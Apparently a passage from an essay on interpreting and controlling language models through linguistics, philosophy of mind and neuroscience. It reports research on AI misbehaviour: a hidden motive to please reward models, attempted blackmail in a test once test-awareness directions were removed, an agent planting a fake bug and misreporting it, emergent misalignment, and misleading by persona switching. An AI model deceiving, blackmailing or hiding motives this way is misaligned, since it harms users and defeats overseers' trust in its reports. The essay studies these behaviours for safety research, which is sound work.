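Schiffman's experiment is a good example of a linguistic concept giving people control over a model. They can predict which verbs will change, find the direction responsible and reverse it. However, the models already got most verbs right, so people can only use this control to make a model's grammar worse. None of these studies made a model safer or more reliable.

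It would also be harder to repeat this success with more complicated behaviour. Schiffman tested the same six models on sentences that mention two people, such as Mary and John, and then break off after "John gave a drink to". To predict the next word, "Mary", a model has to notice which name occurs twice and choose the other one. Reversing a small group of directions at the last word reversed the models' answers, but when he removed those directions, the models still mostly answered correctly. To bring performance near chance, he also had to remove directions at the repeated name, for a total of between 16 and 143, depending on the model.

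A developer who wanted to remove a dangerous ability could run into the same problem. Editing one set of directions might reliably change the model's answers in tests while the ability remained intact in other parts of the model.

Linguistics helped with subject-verb agreement partly because linguists can say exactly which verb form is correct. Developers would have to define the behaviour they want to control almost as precisely. They can't use grammar to determine whether an answer is deceptive, because a lie and an honest mistake can consist of the same words.

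## Why explaining a language model may require a theory of mind

Here, "theory of mind" means a scientific account of what beliefs, goals and reasoning are and how a physical system can have them, though psychologists use the term for the ability to guess what other people are thinking. Developers who want an honest model may need a scientific account like this, because a lie differs from an honest mistake in what the speaker believes and wants.

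### Good at language and good at thought

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2023) argues that language is only part of what a model has to master. It distinguishes formal competence, which is knowledge of the rules and patterns of a language, such as which verb goes with which subject, from functional competence, which is the ability to use language in the world. Functional competence also takes reasoning and knowledge of facts. In "The trophy didn't fit in the suitcase because it was too small," for example, a reader needs more than grammar to know that "it" is the suitcase.

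The two abilities rely on different brain mechanisms. *Large Language Models* (2023), a paper on what such models understand, repeats Mahowald and colleagues' example of people with aphasia, who have lost much of their language. Some of them can still compose music, solve logic puzzles and work out what another person is thinking.

Mahowald and colleagues found models surprisingly good at linguistic form but inconsistent at everything else. They suggested that a model might need separate mechanisms to match humans at both. If so, researchers could fully explain a model's grammar and still know little about how it plans or deceives. *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) objects to separating language from thought so sharply. Adults may use different parts of the brain for language and thought even if the two developed together in childhood.

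Models have become much better at functional tasks since 2023, so researchers can now check whether formal and functional mechanisms separated as models improved. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) compared the parts that several models use for different tasks. Formal and functional tasks shared few parts, as predicted. But the formal tasks also shared few parts with one another, so the models didn't seem to have a single language system like the brain's. Another measure, how well the parts for one task can perform a different one, did distinguish formal tasks from functional ones.

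### Reading beliefs and goals

People already have a way to predict a system that thinks, which Dennett called the intentional stance. We can predict a chess program without knowing anything about its code by asking what a player who knows the rules and wants to win would do. Dennett held that if we can reliably predict a system this way, it really has beliefs and goals.

Judging an agent by its behavior works less well when the difference between two motives matters. Suppose a coding agent deletes a log file. It may want to free some space and believe the file is a duplicate, or want to hide a mistake and believe the file is the only record. Both explanations fit what it did, and an agent with something to hide may behave well whenever people are watching.

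Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, wants researchers to work out a model's beliefs and goals from its internals. He argues that finding features is not enough. If the features for "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Knowing the whole statement isn't enough either, because a model that believes banks often refuse loans to some group is very different from one that has this as a goal. Philosophers call beliefs, goals and suppositions propositional attitudes, because each combines a statement with an attitude towards it.

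Chalmers's long-term aim is a "thought log", a running list of a system's most important attitudes. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then a judgement, with 80 per cent confidence, that moving the queen to f8 will win, then the goal of making that move.

To write such a log, researchers need a theory of what makes an internal state a belief about one thing rather than another. Most philosophers' theories say that what a state represents depends on what it carries information about, what the system uses it for, or both. Researchers test the first with probes and the second by changing the state.

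Chalmers describes a study by Kenneth Li and colleagues that meets both conditions. They trained a network to play the board game Othello and used probes on its activations to read which tiles were on which squares. When they changed the activations for a black tile on e4 to those for a white one, the network chose moves that suited a white tile there.

The researchers had to train a separate probe for each statement, so they could find only beliefs they had already thought of. Some apparent beliefs are also odd. A model edited to locate the Eiffel Tower in Rome will advise tourists to fly to Rome to see it, but it won't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", as a person who believed this would. We could call this half a belief, or decide that "belief" is the wrong word. Chalmers expects that researchers will have to replace such everyday categories with better ones,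 and that this will take decades.

With a reliable log, developers could tell whether a false answer was a lie. Existing methods mostly look for something like belief or knowledge, and much less work has been done on goals. A theory of mind also matters in practice, because someone has to label examples of lies to train a lie detector. They must decide whether to include a villain's lines in a story, or a false answer that the model would correct if asked, and their decisions will affect which statements the detector flags.

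### The Assistant as a character

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose a simpler way to use psychology. To predict the next words of a story, a model has to keep track of what the characters know and want. They gave the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 the beginning of a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. In the model's continuation, David writes her a lukewarm reference. On this view, pretraining teaches a model to simulate a huge range of characters, and fine-tuning selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character people are mainly talking to when they chat with Claude.

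Each training example then works as evidence about what the Assistant is like. Suppose that the model starts out giving a 99 per cent probability to a helpful Assistant and 1 per cent to a malicious one. A helpful programmer would slip a hidden security flaw into someone's code once in 1,000 times, and a malicious one half the time. After one example with such a flaw, the probability that the Assistant is malicious is

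(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001) = 0.83

If the user had asked for the flaw to use in a security class, both characters would probably have supplied it, so the probability would have stayed near 1 per cent. This explains why insecure code made GPT-4o broadly malicious in one experiment but not the other. Training doesn't literally carry out this calculation, and Marks and colleagues think the strictest version of the idea is too strong.

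They also cite other results that fit this explanation. A model trained to use archaic names for birds also said that the United States had 38 states, the number in the late nineteenth century. Another model learned from documents that an AI called Pangolin answers in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although it had never seen an example of Pangolin's answers.

The theory also suggests how developers should train models. If a model is told to keep something confidential, they should train it to say "I can't tell you" rather than "I don't know", because a liar would give the second answer. They should also train it on stories about admirable AIs, which reduced blackmail in *Teaching Claude Why*.

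Researchers had found most of these results before Marks and colleagues wrote, so the theory mainly explains them after the fact. It is also rather hard to refute. When a model writes that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, a mistake few educated people would make, Marks and colleagues suggest that it is portraying the Assistant badly, like a novelist who gets the science wrong. This may be true, but then humanlike behaviour supports the theory and most strange behaviour doesn't count against it. Text that served some purpose other than portraying the character would count against it.

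How much this matters for control depends on whether anything besides the Assistant has goals. Some people picture the underlying model as a shoggoth, a monster from horror fiction, wearing the Assistant as a mask. Others compare it to an operating system that runs the character and has no goals of its own.

In one experiment, a user writes that a coin toss will decide between a harmless question about dice and a request for help poisoning a city's water, and the text stops just before the result. The next word is still part of the user's message. Even so, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with the harmless outcome 88 per cent of the time and the harmful one 1 per cent of the time. Over 50 versions of the test, its base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal chances. The Assistant's preferences had affected text that the Assistant wasn't writing. Marks and colleagues don't claim to know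 whether the underlying model has acquired preferences of its own or whether the Assistant character's traits influence everything the model writes.

They also describe a kind of deception that a search for dishonest intentions would miss. Suppose developers train a model to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play Alice, who knows the results and lies. Or it could play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020, whenever someone mentions those Olympics. Bob doesn't know the results, so no character is lying, but the user is still misled.

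These predictions rely on everyday knowledge of people and stories more than on a science of the mind. Anyone could have guessed that a person who secretly sabotages code probably has other bad intentions. Yet emergent misalignment surprised experts, perhaps because they weren't thinking of the model as a character.

### A workspace for silent reasoning

Global workspace theory, an idea from neuroscience, led to a more detailed account of a model's internals. According to the theory, many specialised processes in the brain work at once without our noticing. A small part of their results enters a workspace that all of them can use, and we can talk about and reason with only what is in that workspace.

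Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Claude, without taking a position on whether Claude has experiences. Since people can put the contents of the workspace into words, they searched for directions in the activations that make the model more likely to say a particular word at some later point. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, takes its name from the mathematical term for a table showing how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. They build and use it as follows:

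1. Run the model on a text and choose a layer and a token.
2. Calculate how a slight change in each activation there would change the last layer's activations, at that token and at later ones.
3. Repeat this for many tokens in 1,000 texts and average the results in a table, J.
4. To read a new activation vector h from that layer, multiply it by J and turn the result into a score for every token, as the model does after its last layer.

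In symbols, with U for the table that turns the last layer's activations into scores,

lens(h) = softmax(U × norm(J × h))

where "norm" is the model's usual rescaling. The highest-scoring tokens form a short list of words that the activation tends to make the model say.

The averaging is important. Suppose that one direction stands for spiders, and that a small push along it changes the scores of two words like this:

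| Text | "spider" | "eight" |
|---|---|---|
| A question about how many legs an animal has | +1 | +4 |
| A question about which animal spins webs | +4 | 0 |
| A story set in a garden | +4 | 0 |
| Average | +3 | +1.3 |

If we looked only at the first text, we would label this direction "eight". Averaging over the texts gives the right label because the model uses the idea of a spider differently in each one.

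Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers the lens showed "spider", which is in neither the question nor the answer. They then measured how strongly the activations pointed along the directions for "spider" and "ant" and swapped the two values. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time.

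In another experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French". When they asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the answer changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model apparently represents the language in at least two ways and uses only one of them to answer questions about it.

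The researchers also suppressed the ten most active of these directions at every token, not counting those for words the model was about to say. The model could still judge whether sentences were grammatical and did well on multiple-choice exams about facts, but its sonnets got much worse, and at the strongest setting it got almost every two-step question wrong. The division seems to be between routine and flexible processing, which resembles but doesn't match the split between form and thought that Mahowald and colleagues proposed.

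### What the lens adds to control

Natural language autoencoders describe an activation in whole sentences, whereas the lens only lists words. But the lens takes much less compute to run and doesn't require training another model. Gurnee and colleagues tried it on the version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that other researchers had trained to please preference models and to hide that motive. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in the lens's output even when the user asked for 17 times 23, and never appeared for a model without the hidden motive. However, Gurnee and colleagues knew which words to look for, and an auditor might not.

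They also returned to the test that tempts a model to blackmail an executive. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did so in 180 attempts, and it wrote that it was in a test in 71 per cent of them. When the researchers removed the directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", that share fell to 3 per cent, and the model attempted blackmail 13 times. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Nanda considers this less reliable than the other experiments, because removing the directions may mainly stop the model from writing that it's in a test, and what it writes affects what it does. He still expects part of the effect to be real.

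The best evidence that the theory can improve control comes from a new kind of training. If a model reasons silently with things it could say, changing what it would say when interrupted should also change how it reasons when it isn't. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted unfinished tasks with a question, such as whether there were principles the model should be considering, and trained Claude Haiku 4.5 only on thoughtful answers. They then tested the model without these questions. In one test, it had to report on the progress of an AI agent that had failed to find a software bug and had planted a fake one. The average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 after training, on a scale where 0 is a full confession and 1 is presenting the fake bug as real. When the researchers removed the directions for ethical words that the training had strengthened, the score rose to 0.22. Removing the same directions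 from the original model made no difference.

In a second test, which gave the model secret instructions to mislead users, the same training lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.05, but removing the directions raised it only to 0.23. Removing them also made the original model worse, so the explanation is less complete for this test.

Nanda repeated the main experiments on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, and is convinced that models keep intermediate results in a space of this kind. He expects the lens to miss things and give false positives, so he would use it to suggest explanations rather than confirm them. He thinks other theories could also have inspired the new training, and he finds the comparison with a global workspace the least interesting of the paper's claims. His own explanation is that a model that works in several steps has to store its intermediate results somewhere, and that it's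 efficient for many circuits to share a format.

Neuroscience gave the researchers a good idea of what to look for, but they might have found it without neuroscience. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that routine processing bypasses this space, so the lens might not show a bad behaviour that had become routine through repetition.

### Who loves whom

A list of words also leaves out how the ideas fit together. If the lens shows "John", "loves" and "Mary", we can't tell who loves whom.

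The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that neural networks in general have this problem. They observed that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They called this systematicity and explained it by supposing that thoughts, like sentences, have parts that can change places. Someone could build a network that represented only one of these thoughts, so the fact that a mind is a network wouldn't explain why people can always think both. If a network's representations did have movable parts, in their view, the network would just be another way of building a system that manipulates symbols, and the symbols would explain its thinking.

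This matters for control because developers can't test every combination of ideas. If a model is systematic, they can learn something about untested combinations from tested ones. If it's a patchwork, it might refuse a request but comply after someone swaps two of the words.

In 2018 the cognitive scientist Brenden Lake and the linguist Marco Baroni found that Fodor and Pylyshyn's worry was justified for the networks of the time. Networks that had learned "jump", "walk" and "walk twice" usually failed on "jump twice". But in 2023 they trained a network on a long series of small invented languages, and it handled new combinations about as well as people did. So networks can learn to be systematic, although their design doesn't guarantee it.

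Researchers have also found something like movable parts inside models. Chalmers discusses work by Jiahai Feng and colleagues on texts about who lives where. Their probes detect names and countries separately. When a text says that Greg lives in Italy, the activations for "Greg" and "Italy" have matching values in one part, and another probe uses this match to pair them. The researchers can then tell from the activations that Greg lives in Italy, but only in very simple texts.

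Gurnee and colleagues tested whether different parts of a model can use the same idea. When they replaced the idea of France with China, the model gave China's capital, language or continent, depending on the question. But swaps like this produced the expected answer in only 76 of 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. The swaps failed mostly where the lens had barely detected the original idea, so some of the failures may come from the lens rather than the model. It is harder to explain in this way why the edit to the fact about the Eiffel Tower worked in only one direction.

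### Human words for something that isn't human

A more basic objection is that human categories may mislead us about such a different system. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude not to think about the Golden Gate Bridge while it copied out an unrelated sentence. The lens still showed "bridge", along with "damn". Across 40 topics, "damn" appeared in 82 per cent of such trials, compared with 30 per cent for the base model, and never when the instruction was to think about the topic. The researchers point out that the word may be a response to the instruction rather than to any failure, so it doesn't establish that Claude noticed its failure and was annoyed.

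Dehaene and Naccache developed the version of workspace theory that inspired the study, so they may be especially inclined to see a likeness between Claude and the brain. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they call the study a landmark but advise caution and list several differences. Loops between brain areas keep a thought going, while signals in Claude pass through the layers in one direction. Claude also has no body and no lasting memory of its past. The lens finds about 25 active words at a time, which seem to represent only about six separate ideas, compared with three or four items in human working memory.

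Researchers can partly answer the objection with interventions. Replacing the direction for "spider" changed the number of legs the model gave, whatever we call that direction. But a human word is useful because it lets us make many other predictions, and an experiment confirms only the ones it tests. If the lens shows "panic" when a model is about to fake a result, we may expect the model to do other things that panicking people do, such as calm down when reassured, but the readout doesn't support that expectation.

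Abeba Birhane and Marek McGann go further in *Large Models of What?* (2024). They belong to the enactive school, which studies thinking as something living beings do with their bodies and with one another. They argue that no amount of data can capture language, because language is an activity rather than a collection of text. People take part in a conversation and have something to lose if it goes wrong. A language model has no body, doesn't take part in this sense and risks nothing, so they conclude that it doesn't have language as people do.

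Even if they are right about all of this, the experiments still changed the models' answers, whether or not those answers were language in the full sense. Their argument matters more when we rely on what a model tells us. We trust a colleague's promise partly because she would suffer if she broke it. If breaking a promise has no consequences for a model, its promise to follow the rules is only evidence about what it will do, and developers have to find out how reliable that evidence is.

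### Governing people without neuroscience

Parents, employers and governments shape what people do through habit, incentives and law, though few of them know how a brain works. Developers might hope to control models the same way.

The obvious reply is that legislators are people too, so they know what it's like to lose money or be disgraced, and they can draw on thousands of years of experience with how others react. On this view, governing people relies on an understanding so familiar that nobody thinks of it as a theory, so it doesn't show that control is possible without understanding.

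This reply is partly right, but sharing a nature with people doesn't always make them predictable. In 1902 the French colonial government in Hanoi paid a reward for every rat's tail. Officials soon noticed live rats without tails. People were cutting off the tails and releasing the rats to breed. The officials hadn't foreseen this, although they were human too. Their shared nature helped more afterwards, when they could easily see why people had done it.

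With long experience, people can also learn to control something very unlike themselves without understanding how it works. Beekeepers calmed bees with smoke for thousands of years before anyone knew why it worked, and bees are much less like us than Claude seems to be. But developers have no comparable experience with each new model.

If Marks and colleagues are right, the reply is weaker than it looks, because the Assistant is made from human writing and we know a lot about characters like it. They compare training a model to raising a child, who learns to bully if praised for bullying but learns to act if praised for playing a bully in a school play. With this practical knowledge of people, we can correctly predict what happens when developers tell a model that cheating is acceptable in a particular task. We can't use it to predict that one character, Bob, will take over from another,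 Alice, when someone mentions the Olympics, since no person works that way.

Incentives are harder to transfer from people to models. Prison deters people because they have one life and would lose years of it. A model may write that it fears punishment because characters in its position would, and nobody knows how much this would affect its behavior. But developers can put the same model in the same situation 1,000 times or change its weights, which no government can do to a person.

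Laws don't give reliable control in the engineer's sense either. Every country forbids murder, but murderers still kill five or six of every 100,000 people in the world each year. Societies survive this because one murderer can usually kill only a few people. A single failure to control nerve agents could kill thousands, so governments restrict the ingredients rather than rely on knowing what people are like. Similarly, developers need no theory of mind to leave dangerous material out of a model's training data, but this stops helping once the model can work out the chemistry on its own.
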